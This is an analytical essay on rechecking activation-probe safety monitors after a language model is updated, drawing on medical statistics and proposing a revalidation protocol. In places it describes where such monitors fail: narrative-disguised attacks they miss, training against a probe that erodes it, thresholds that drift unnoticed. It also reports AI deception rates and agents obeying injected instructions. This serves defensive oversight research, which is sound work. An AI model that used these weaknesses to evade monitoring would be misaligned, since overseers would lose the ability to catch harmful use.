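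Kramár and colleagues' results also show how a single score can hide a probe's weak spots. Their overall error measure gives the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of the rate on hard negatives. This is reasonable if hard negatives are rare and a second classifier checks the flags, but it would suit a product for security professionals less well. The hard-negative figures are also imprecise. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 harmless security conversations, and at that size the 95% interval for the selected probe's 11.5% runs from about 6% to 22%.

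Attacks can also be harder for a probe to detect simply because they come from a different dataset than the one used to train or calibrate it. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. In a 2026 project on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes, Wiryadi found that translating the test prompts into Indonesian lowered AUROC by about 0.01. The gap between synthetic training data and more natural benchmarks was much larger, at 6% to 13%.

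*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, covering nine chat models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. Sim and Park write that average AUROC on the full test set is "dominated by easy, lexically obvious cases". The best single-layer probe averaged 0.941 on all seven benchmarks and 0.868 on the three they had designated as hard. When they trained it on six benchmarks and tested it on the seventh, it averaged 0.842, ranging from 0.751 to 0.975 depending on the benchmark left out.

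Sim and Park also compared logistic regression with class averages for scoring the layers before combining them. Logistic regression did better when the training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks, at 0.954 against 0.911. Both scored 0.889 on a benchmark left out of training, so class averages lost less accuracy there. Mean-shift probes, which also use class averages, had a similar advantage when Alpman and Altun moved them between models. Directions based on class averages may therefore be safer when either the prompts or the model will change.

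### When harmful prompts are rare

Many probe test sets are about half positive, whereas real traffic is nearly all harmless. Medical researchers face the same problem when they recruit patients and healthy controls separately, because they then set the share of sick people in the study themselves. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) explain in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that such a study can estimate recall and the false-positive rate but cannot directly estimate what share of positive results are correct.

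Suppose a probe has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, it correctly flags 800 prompts and wrongly flags 10, so about 99% of its flags are correct. In 100,000 prompts of traffic where one in 1,000 is harmful, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful prompts and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

The calculation is simpler with odds:

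odds that a flag is correct = odds that a prompt is harmful × recall / false-positive rate

Here recall divided by the false-positive rate is 80, so a flag turns even odds into 80 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 into 80 to 999. At the lower starting odds, about 7% of flags are correct. A probe with that precision may still be useful if it only sends prompts to a second classifier, but it would be a poor basis for banning users.

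A probe's flags are less reliable when harmful prompts are rare, and alarming but harmless prompts make this worse. If such prompts push the false-positive rate to 7.8%, as in the earlier example, and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, only about 1% of flags are correct.

A change in how common harmful prompts are does not by itself affect a probe's recall or false-positive rate, but the kinds of prompts tend to change too. Usher-Smith and colleagues write that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower recall, but also fewer false positives, where the disease is rarer. Similarly, a probe developed on flagrant attacks and alarming harmless prompts might miss more attacks in ordinary traffic but raise fewer false alarms.

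### Why a successor meets different cases

A new model can change the spectrum of cases even if its activations are so similar to the old model's that the probe scores every text the same. None of these studies measured how traffic changed after a developer released a successor, so the size of the change can only be inferred. There is better evidence on how such changes would affect a probe.

People are likely to give a more capable agent longer tasks. Suppose a probe scores a session in chunks and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each harmless chunk. If the errors are independent, it will flag 5% of harmless sessions with 50 chunks and 39% of those with 500. Real errors probably cluster within sessions, which would make the increase smaller, but a false-positive rate measured on short sessions would still be too low for long ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber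 Misuse* (2026) addresses this by setting the probe's threshold on whole sessions, so that it flags at most 5% of harmless ones. With that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new agent sessions. The 5% limit applies to sessions like those used to set the threshold, and a successor's sessions may be longer.

Persistent attackers may also disguise their requests more often if a successor refuses blatant ones more reliably. Gemini's selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks hidden in narratives, compared with 8.6% of short, direct ones. A model that is better at security work may also attract more security professionals, whose harmless prompts sound alarming. The rise from 5% to 20% in the earlier example is hypothetical, but a developer could estimate the real share by sampling traffic before and after a release.

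Two studies give direct evidence that unsafe outputs can become rarer. Zhang and colleagues measured deception rates of 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra. If a probe had 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, 92% of its flags would be correct at the first rate and 58% at the second. Kale and Vishwanath's agents obeyed an injected instruction in 9% to 30% of runs, depending on the agent. The deception that remains in a better-behaved model may also be subtler, because safety training probably removes the obvious kinds first, but neither study tested this.

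Easy test sets can also hide damage to the probe itself, because AUROC can stay close to 1 even when the probe gets worse. Alpman and Altun found nearly perfect transfer for harmful requests, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a test with harder negatives could have shown a larger loss.

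## Resetting thresholds, repairing probes and retraining them

A model update can cut a probe's recall much more than the fall in AUROC suggests, or multiply its false alarms while AUROC stays the same. A developer can respond by moving the threshold, translating the successor's activations or training a new probe. Medical statisticians have similar remedies for prediction models and have worked out how much data each one needs.

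### How a small fall in AUROC becomes a large fall in recall

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread of 1, and those of harmful prompts follow an identical curve centred on d′. The relation AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) then gives d′ for any AUROC. Only 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 spreads above its centre, so a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold of 2.33. Recall is the share of the harmful curve above that point:

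recall = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

If AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.87, d′ falls from 1.81 to 1.59 and recall falls from 30%, or Φ(−0.51), to 23%, or Φ(−0.73). The probe then misses about a quarter of the attacks it used to catch. The same drop in AUROC reduces recall more for a better probe, from 72% to 50% when AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.95.

Real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, but the formula approximates the loss for Duan's four probes. The next table applies it to the probes' median AUROCs before and after an update.

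| Probe | Median fall in AUROC | Predicted fall in recall at 1% false positives | Measured median fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.024 | 10 points | 10 points |
| High stakes | 0.014 | 13 points | 12 points |
| Privacy | 0.089 | 10 points | 7 points |
| Refusal | 0.005 | 7 points | 3 points |

The high-stakes probe lost the most recall, although its AUROC fell by less than a sixth as much as the privacy probe's. At such a strict threshold, the privacy probe had only about 19% recall to lose, according to the formula. At a 5% false-positive rate, the privacy probe lost the most recall of the four probes, 14 points.

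### Thresholds that stop working

These figures assume that the developer has adjusted the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. If the old threshold stays in place, a shift in scores can cause additional errors. For the probe with an AUROC of 0.90 and a threshold of 2.33, an update that raises every score by half a standard deviation leaves AUROC unchanged but increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%. On a service that receives ten million harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from 100,000 to 340,000 a day. Recall would also rise, from 30% to 49%.

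An update that lowers every score by half a spread cuts the false-positive rate to 0.2% and recall to 16%. This is arguably the more dangerous case, because the operator sees fewer alarms and may mistake that for an improvement.

There is little evidence on how frozen thresholds perform after a model update. Tsatsos's probes flagged more of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on distilled models than on base models, although their AUROC hardly changed. Shire and Kim found a milder effect between Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version, where the false-positive rate at the old threshold changed by no more than a factor of two. A change of that size could still add 100,000 false alarms a day on the hypothetical service.

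There is more evidence on what happens when the prompts change but the model stays the same. Tsatsos set thresholds to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but they caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts because the probes gave those prompts lower scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the toxic prompts' mean score was 1.7 to 2.2 standard deviations below that of the unsafe prompts.

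*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a broader test, in which a linear detector and a threshold were fitted to each of 20 domains on a one-billion-parameter model, then applied to the other 19. AUROC was at least 0.79 for all 380 pairs. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in another, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. A developer who checked only a few new domains could easily miss those with high false-positive rates.

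Alpman and Altun set a 5% threshold on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset and then tested it on XSTest's safe prompts. The translated mean-shift probe flagged 31% of them, and a native mean-shift probe flagged 27%. The main cause was therefore the difference between the harmless prompts used to set the threshold and those in the test, rather than translation.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses "calibration transfer" to mean a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate when harmless traffic changes. It warns that curated instruction datasets can differ substantially from real chatbot conversations. A new model may change both the activations and the traffic. Either change can make an old threshold inaccurate, and the resulting errors may add up or partly cancel.

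### Resetting a threshold

The simplest repair is to run harmless prompts through the successor and set the threshold so that the desired share of them scores above it. Alpman and Altun did this with XSTest's 250 safe prompts. They repeatedly split the prompts in half at random, set a 5% threshold on one half and measured false alarms on the other. The false alarm rate was near 5% for every method, but even a probe that returned random numbers would have achieved this, because both halves were drawn at random from the same prompts. The methods differed in recall.

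| Probe on the new model | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Native mean-shift | 86.0% |
| Rotated mean-shift | 81.1% |
| Rotated logistic | 50.7% |
| Mean-shift on angles, all layers | 40.6% |
| Angles to anchors, one layer | 17.7% |
| Logistic on angles, all layers | 6.2% |

A developer who reset the threshold and checked only the false-positive rate would have considered all six probes equally good. The figures for angles are low partly because Alpman and Altun chose encyclopaedia sentences as anchors, but the figures still show that a correct false-positive rate is weak evidence that a probe works.

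Resetting a threshold also requires enough harmless cases to limit the false-positive rate with confidence. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent harmless cases. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when n reaches 59. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives this minimum for a 5% target and a minimum of 29 cases for a 10% target. By the same calculation, a 1% target requires 299 cases and a 0.1% target requires 2,995. A larger sample is better, because with the minimum number of cases the developer has to use the highest score, which may be an outlier that greatly reduces recall.

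The cases must also be independent. One dataset in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 templates for harmless tasks, too few to guarantee even a 10% false-alarm rate, however many variations one generates from each.

Having enough cases to set a threshold does not help if they differ from the test cases. On AgentDojo, a test suite for AI agents that use tools, the researchers had enough harmless cases to be 95% confident that the probe's true rate of false alarms was below 8.9%. The probe then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. Chance would produce a result that extreme less than 0.2% of the time, so the cases used to set the threshold must have differed from the test cases.

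To reset the threshold, a developer can replay recent traffic from the old model through the successor. Most of this traffic needs no labels. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, treating all of them as harmless hardly affects a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. Some methods of choosing the threshold do require labels. Kramár and colleagues, for example, minimise a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks, so they need labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts.

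### How medicine updates a prediction model

When a clinical prediction model performs poorly in a new hospital, researchers can make small or large updates to it. The smallest update changes only the intercept, which raises or lowers every patient's predicted log-odds by the same amount. The next also multiplies the original log-odds by a slope, which makes all the predictions either more extreme or less extreme. A full revision re-estimates every coefficient using data from the new patients. Researchers can go further by adding new predictors or building a new model.

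*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* compares three of these updates for a model of success in fertility treatment. This is how they changed some of its coefficients:

| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Full revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second treatment cycle | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
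| Sperm injected into the egg | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

The new slope shrinks every coefficient by about a quarter. Only the full revision can show that an effect has disappeared, as with sperm injection, or changed direction, as with male infertility. But the full revision can also produce such changes by chance if there are too few patients.

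According to *External validation of the Revised Cardiac Risk Index*, guidance suggests at least ten events (patients who have the outcome) for each number estimated, though some overfitting may remain with fewer than 20 events per number. By the ten-event rule, re-estimating the intercept needs at least ten events, and re-estimating both intercept and slope needs at least 20. In newer calculations, the number of patients needed depends on the model. The plan for *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss* called for 1,810 patients, 293 of them with the outcome, to re-estimate a model with 19 predictors.

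*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) replaces such rules with simulation. Researchers choose a target, such as a 90% chance that the calibration slope will be between 0.9 and 1.1. They then simulate thousands of models at different sample sizes to find the smallest sample that meets the target. The method works for any learning algorithm, so a probe developer could use it.

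Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, proposed a way to choose among the updates once the data are in:

1. Compare a fully revised model with the original. If it doesn't fit the new patients significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with a model that has only a new intercept. If full revision isn't significantly better, change only the intercept.
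3. Otherwise, compare it with a model that has a new intercept and slope. Adopt the full revision only if it is significantly better than this too.

They tried the procedure on a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Its developers had built it on data from hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 new patients whose cancer was found by screening, 49% had indolent cancer. The model ranked these men reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.75, and its slope was almost perfect at 1.01. But its intercept was off by 2.58, so a man with a predicted 20% chance of indolent cancer actually had about a 77% chance.

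All three updates fitted significantly better than the original because each included a new intercept. A researcher who tested only full revision against the original would have adopted an overfitted model, with an estimated slope of 0.86 in future patients. The closed testing procedure stopped at the second step and changed only the intercept. With more data or larger differences, it selects a more extensive update. For a model of death after brain injury, it selected full revision using data from 822 patients, though AUROC rose by only 0.01.

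Other researchers broadly agree with this caution. *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models* (Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues, 2004) concluded that small updates were better than full revisions unless the new sample was relatively large and researchers shrank the new coefficients towards their recalibrated values. The review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* found a consensus that building a new model from scratch wastes the information in a reasonable existing one. It found no such guidance for updating deep neural networks.

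### The equivalent repairs for a probe

Most of the medical updates have a counterpart for probes.

| Clinical prediction model | Safety probe | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | New threshold | Hundreds or thousands of harmless prompts |
| New intercept and slope | Recalibrated scores | Labelled prompts of both classes |
| Conversion between two assays | Realigned activations | Unlabelled prompts run through both models |
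| Partial revision | Correction trained on a few labels | A few dozen labelled prompts |
| Full revision | Retrained probe | The old labelled texts, or new ones |
| New model | New layer, design or training data | Usually more labelled texts |

Resetting a threshold has the same effect as changing the intercept, because adding 0.5 to every score flags the same prompts as lowering the threshold by 0.5. Changing the slope as well makes no further difference if the probe only compares a score with a threshold. For example, doubling both the scores and the threshold leaves every decision the same. The slope matters only if someone reads the score as a probability or combines it with other scores.

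Changing a probe's intercept or giving it a new positive slope cannot improve its ranking of examples. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* makes this point about medical recalibration, and it also applies to probes. In the bell-curve example, moving the threshold completely repairs a shift of half a spread, but it cannot recover the recall lost when AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.87. To recover that recall, the developer has to change the probe's direction.

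The effort each repair takes also differs between medicine and probes. Re-estimating a medical model requires new patients with known outcomes, and collecting them may take years. A probe developer who still has the old labelled prompts can run them through the successor in minutes. Full revision is one of the most demanding updates in medicine, but for a probe it can therefore take less effort than collecting representative traffic to set a new threshold.

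### Duan's repair test

Duan tested whether a developer could repair a frozen probe without any labels. For each fine-tuned model and layer, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models and fitted a map A that turns the new activations back into the old ones. The old probe then scores a new activation x′ as

s = w · (A x′) + b

This keeps w and b unchanged. If the map doesn't repair the probe, Duan's procedure moves on to recalibrating the scores, then to training on a few labels and finally to full retraining. A repair counts as successful if it recovers at least half the lost AUROC or raises AUROC above 0.70.

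The test covered 216 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample. In 105 of them, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. The map repaired the probe in the other 111.

| Probe | Combinations needing repair, out of 54 | AUROC on the original model | AUROC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853 to 0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954 to 0.958 |
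| High stakes | 24 | Not given | Not given |
| Refusal | 9 | Not given | Not given |

The privacy result is the most impressive because those probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC. Duan also tried random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts. Both made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from matching the two models' activations, not from transforming activations in general.

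The 100% success rate depends partly on a lenient criterion. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 and recovered to 0.90 would count as repaired, even though, by the bell-curve formula, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would have fallen from 50% to 19% and recovered only to 30%. This is less of a concern for the privacy and harmfulness probes, which recovered nearly completely. However, the figures are for the best label-free result in each case, and a developer without labels might not know which version of the map to choose.

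Duan also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but the test measured success by AUROC, which recalibration cannot change, so it could not have detected such a need. A map that restores the old activations should also bring scores back towards their old range, so the old threshold may well work again, but these results don't show whether it does. Because the map was always enough, the test also never established when a developer would need a few labels or full retraining.

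Duan's retrained probes had a median recovery of 98.1%, about the same as the realigned ones. So on a model with the same architecture, the choice between retraining and realignment depends mostly on whether the labelled texts still exist.

### The case for always retraining

If retraining is so easy and effective, a developer could skip the diagnosis and retrain every probe after every update. Alpman and Altun prefer native retraining whenever the source texts are accessible. Shire and Kim describe work by Das and Fioretto, who found that probes from Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at most layers of its chat version and who advise retraining after fine-tuning. Tsatsos's results also support retraining, since native probes beat frozen ones on all eight successors.

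The argument is strongest when a developer has trained the model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares a frozen probe with one refitted from scratch after each update. The refitted probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° during training. At that angle, the simple cos θ calculation predicts that a frozen probe would keep none of its separation. The refitted probe could still detect harmful requests because the model still encoded them linearly.

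*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) gives reason for caution about automatic refitting. It tested several policies for updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter added about 456 new patients and 60 deaths.

| Policy | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.791 |
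| New intercept every quarter | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| Refit every quarter, on that quarter's patients | 0.570 | 0.021 |
| Refit every quarter, on the last eight quarters' patients | 0.602 | 0.761 |

Refitting 15 parameters on 60 deaths produced a model that ranked patients worse than the original model did. Its calibration slope was 0.021, which means its predictions were far too extreme to use. Adding older patients to each refit removed most of the problem.

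This warning applies less to a developer who still has the old labelled texts, because they can retrain on the whole original dataset rather than only a small batch of new cases. Duan fitted each probe on at most about 600 prompts, although each Qwen2.5-7B activation has 3,584 numbers. The rule of ten events per coefficient would have required more than 35,000 harmful prompts. Probes can work with far fewer because developers usually penalise large weights and the classes are often easy to separate.

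The warning does apply when the developer has to collect new labels, as with sycophancy or deception. A probe retrained on only a few new labels may be worse than the old one, and a mean-shift or realigned probe may be safer. Using a larger model doesn't always solve this, as Wu and Wei found with streaming probes on Qwen2.5.

Developers who retrain a probe without first testing the old one also miss the chance to learn how badly that kind of update damages that kind of probe. This is useful to know if customers will fine-tune the model themselves and keep the original probe. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats the advice from medicine to measure a prediction model's performance in new data before updating it. If the new model has the same shape as the old one, testing the old probe takes almost no extra compute, because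 the developer has already extracted the activations needed for retraining.

The main weakness of always retraining is that each new probe is untested. Testing it on held-out prompts from the old dataset is only internal validation, which carries over any bias in those prompts.

Old datasets may be too small even for that. Duan's harmfulness test set had about 150 prompts in each class. If a retrained probe flagged none of the harmless ones, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 2%, so the developer could not confirm a 1% rate. If it caught 80% of the harmful ones, the 95% interval for its recall would be about 74% to 86%.

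Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events for an external validation, and ideally 200 or more. Testing the retinopathy model took 200 events, and re-estimating it took a similar number, 293. But a probe that can be trained on a few dozen labelled examples may need several times as many for a proper test.

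## A revalidation protocol for a new model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use classifiers that read activations, and have published tests of these classifiers or of the safeguards around them. They have published far less about how they recheck a probe when the underlying model changes.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic gives the most detail. The cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 again combine a probe that screens all traffic with a second classifier that checks what the probe flags. To test the combination, Anthropic tried harmful examples on several models, each with its own safeguards. It also sampled defensive security work from the traffic of two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and measured how much of it the new safeguards would block. An automated attacker also tried to bypass the safeguards on four models, with up to 400 model calls per session.

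These tests cover the whole system, and Anthropic gives no separate results for the probe in its chapter on cyber safeguards. Nor does it explain there whether it retrained the probe for Fable 5.1 or how it set the threshold. The published results are also weak evidence about the probe. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the set of harmful examples, so the probe could get somewhat worse at harder attacks without affecting the score. Anthropic also drew some of its test traffic from its monitoring probes, so any kind of request those probes fail to flag would be missing from that part of the test.

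*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, which has an Anthropic co-author, states that "the probe must be retrained" for each new model. Anthropic probably does this, but the paper does not describe company policy.

OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, it tested whether the safeguards still covered every jailbreak found in earlier rounds and began a new round of attacks. Retesting old jailbreaks is worthwhile, but OpenAI has had the most opportunity to fix those. OpenAI does not mention rechecking the activation classifiers themselves.

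OpenAI also uses probes in capability tests, according to a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. The probes identify refusals, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The passage does not define these probes, but they are presumably activation probes. If a probe stopped recognising a new model's refusals, OpenAI would count those refusals as failures and the upper estimate would be too low.

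Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their main experiments only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results are evidence about how well probes transfer to new prompts, not to new models.

All three companies may run fuller checks than they publish. Outsiders can't tell.

### Standards to borrow from medicine

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, such as where the data came from, how they defined the outcome and how they chose the sample size. PROBAST+AI is a companion tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. Its questions cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, including whether the people who determined the outcome already knew the predictors, which could have influenced their judgment.

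*From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that better methods and reporting are not enough, and that developers should define who will use a model, where, and what action should follow from its output before choosing data and methods. It also lists version control and change control among the obligations that continue after release.

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a medical device. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, provided that they pass the tests in the plan.

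A probe developer could write a similar plan. It might cover retraining a probe on a fine-tuned model or a larger sibling, but not extending the probe to a new kind of harm. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas a probe developer would be judging its own. Giving an outside reviewer a dated copy would at least make it harder to change the rules after seeing the results.

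The six steps below are a proposal, not an established standard. They combine these medical rules with the evidence on probes.

### Step 1: list the changes that trigger a recheck

Duan recommends revalidating probes after any change to a model's weights, and running quick checks after quantisation, which occasionally does harm. The table extends these recommendations to other kinds of change.

| Change | Minimum recheck | Basis |
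|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Old probe and threshold on part of the test set | Duan |
| Fine-tuning, including by a customer | Full test of the old probe and a native one | Duan |
| Distillation | Full test of the old probe and a native one | Tsatsos |
| Larger sibling or new generation | New probe and choice of layer, full test, silent trial | *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* |
| Training against the probe's score | New probe, plus a monitor that played no part in training | *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* |
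| New chat format | Old probe and threshold on part of the test set | Shire and Kim |
| Longer inputs or new uses | New test cases of that kind, silent trial | Kramár and colleagues |
| New policy on what to block | New labels where the policy changed, retraining, full test | Anthropic |

The last row applies even when the language model stays the same. Anthropic allows all users of Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocks the same work on compiled programs, where it considers the technique more often used for attacks. A request to find bugs in source code could therefore be a correct positive for Fable 5 but a false alarm for Fable 5.1, so even labels that depend only on the prompt can go out of date.

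### Ranking what to check first

A developer with dozens of probes may not be able to test them all at once. Duan trained models to predict how much a frozen probe's AUROC will change on an updated model, without running the probe on that model. The inputs include the type of update, the probe's task and layer, its accuracy on the original model, and the distance between the average activations of its two classes.

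To test these predictors, Duan left one group of cases out of the training data at a time and compared the predicted order of the losses with the real order. Duan also compared the predictors with lookup tables of average losses, such as the average for each combination of update and task. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
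|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One type of update | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One probe task | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One language model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The ranking saves work. By rechecking only the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk, Duan found up to 38 percentage points more of the large falls than with a cruder ordering. But Duan rightly describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification".

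None of the predictor's inputs come from the updated model, so it would make the same prediction for a normal fine-tune and for one that went badly wrong. Its average error was about 0.024 AUROC, which is large compared with the median drop of 0.037 after LoRA. It also predicts only AUROC, so it cannot detect a threshold that no longer works.

The predictor was least helpful for an unfamiliar language model. It beat the lookup table by 0.026, less than the 0.05 Duan had set as the standard for success, and Duan had only two language models to work with. For a new model, a developer might do almost as well with a simple rule, such as checking privacy probes first after any fine-tuning. The predictor does not apply to a wider model, because there is no frozen probe to run.

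### Step 2: write down the claim before testing

Following Si and colleagues, the developer should write down what the probe is for and what happens when it flags a prompt. A claim might read: "On English chat and coding traffic to this model, version 3 of the probe catches at least 85% of requests for help with cyberattacks and flags at most 1.5% of harmless prompts. Flagged prompts go to a second classifier." The developer should also record the threshold, or the rule for setting it, and the largest acceptable drop in performance compared with the old probe.

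An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool for judging that loss, because a small test can show no significant difference even when the loss is serious. Suppose the old probe caught 90 of 100 attacks and the new one catches 84 of a different 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 3.

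A non-inferiority test assumes that the new probe is unacceptably worse than the old one until the data show otherwise. The developer chooses the largest acceptable loss in performance, the margin, and accepts the probe only if the whole confidence interval excludes losses larger than that. With a margin of three points, an interval from a two-point loss to a one-point gain would pass, but an interval from a five-point loss to a four-point gain would fail, even though its midpoint is close to zero. Collecting too few cases widens the interval and makes the probe more likely to fail, so the developer has a reason to collect enough.

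In drug trials, researchers often set the margin at a fraction of the old drug's advantage over a placebo. For a probe, the equivalent of a placebo is whatever the developer would use instead. If the old probe catches 90% of attacks and a text-only classifier catches 80%, a ten-point margin would allow a new probe that is no better than the classifier. A five-point margin would preserve at least half of the advantage. The developer should also convert the margin into a number of missed attacks. On a service that receives 1,000 attacks a day, a three-point loss means missing 30 more of them.

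The claim needs a fixed minimum recall as well as a margin, because small losses can accumulate. If each new probe's recall is three points lower than the last one's, every probe might pass, but recall would drop from 90% to 75% after five updates. The developer also has to compare the probes at the same false-positive rate, or the new one could match the old one's recall by flagging more prompts.

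### Step 3: run both models on the same prompts

The developer runs the test prompts through both models and saves the scores, as a laboratory does in a bridging study. Testing both probes on the same attacks also reduces the number of attacks needed, because only those on which the probes disagree affect the difference in recall. For a 95% interval and an 80% chance of passing when the two probes are equally good, the approximate number is

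n = 7.85 × d / m²

where d is the share of attacks that exactly one of the probes catches and m is the margin.

| Design | Attacks needed, 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Same attacks, probes disagree on 6% | 524 | 189 |
| Same attacks, probes disagree on 10% | 873 | 314 |
| Different attacks for each probe, both with 90% recall | 1,570 each | 566 each |

The comparison should include a native probe, a text-only classifier and, where possible, the old probe, either frozen or translated, even if the developer plans to replace it.

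For a text-only comparison, Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request. Flash missed 21% of attacks hidden in narratives, while the probe they selected missed 42%. But Flash missed 9% of known jailbreaks and the probe only 2%. They then combined the two by having Flash judge only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. The combination had a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Cunningham and colleagues also got better results by combining linear probes with external classifiers.

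If a text-only classifier matches the native probe on every kind of case, the test may be too easy, or the probe's only advantage may be that it needs less compute. If the text-only classifier is clearly better on some kinds of cases, the developer can use it for those.

Some probes also vary by chance between training runs. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on their validation data. Another version often did much better on the test data, but if a developer chose it for that reason, its test score would be too high.

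### Step 4: lock the test set

Nobody should use the final test cases to train a probe or to choose its layer, starting point or threshold. The developer should also keep them out of the language model's training data, because a model trained on those prompts may respond to them unusually.

The set should cover different levels of difficulty, lengths, languages and kinds of agent task, with harmful and harmless cases in each group. If a label depends on the model's behaviour, the developer has to run the successor and label its answers. Labellers should not see the probes' scores, to guard against the bias that PROBAST+AI warns about.

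To estimate recall within a margin of error e, the number of positive cases needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected recall. For 90% recall within three points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 cases.

| Expected recall | Positives needed, within 3 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 385 | 139 |
| 80% | 683 | 246 |
| 50% | 1,068 | 385 |

These numbers apply only if the cases are independent. If each attack has k versions and the correlation between their results is r, the developer needs 1 + (k − 1)r times as many cases. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the developer needs 2,118 cases instead of 385.

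Suppose the claim about false positives is that the probe flags fewer than one harmless prompt in 1,000. As with setting a threshold, about 3,000 independent harmless prompts are enough for 95% confidence if the probe flags none of them.

This is the smallest test that can support the claim, and it often rejects good probes. A probe with a true rate of 0.05% would raise at least one alarm in 3,000 prompts 78% of the time. A test that allows up to 12 alarms in 19,440 prompts gives the same confidence, and this probe would pass it about 82% of the time. The larger test need not take much more labelling if the prompts come from ordinary traffic. Almost all of them will be harmless, so people need to check only the ones the probe flags.

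A clean result applies only to the kinds of prompt tested. OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

It is more practical to apply the formal non-inferiority test to the whole set of cases and give each group a minimum recall than to require every group to pass its own test. The minimums prevent strong results on easy prompts from hiding a large drop in recall on hard ones. Requiring every group to pass would be too strict, because if there are eight independent groups and an unchanged probe has an 80% chance of passing in each, it has only a 17% chance of passing in all of them.

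### Step 5: run a silent trial

In a silent trial, the new probe scores live traffic but nobody acts on its scores. Hospitals sometimes test prediction models this way before showing the results to doctors. For a new language model, the developer could give a small share of users access and use a text-only classifier for blocking during the trial.

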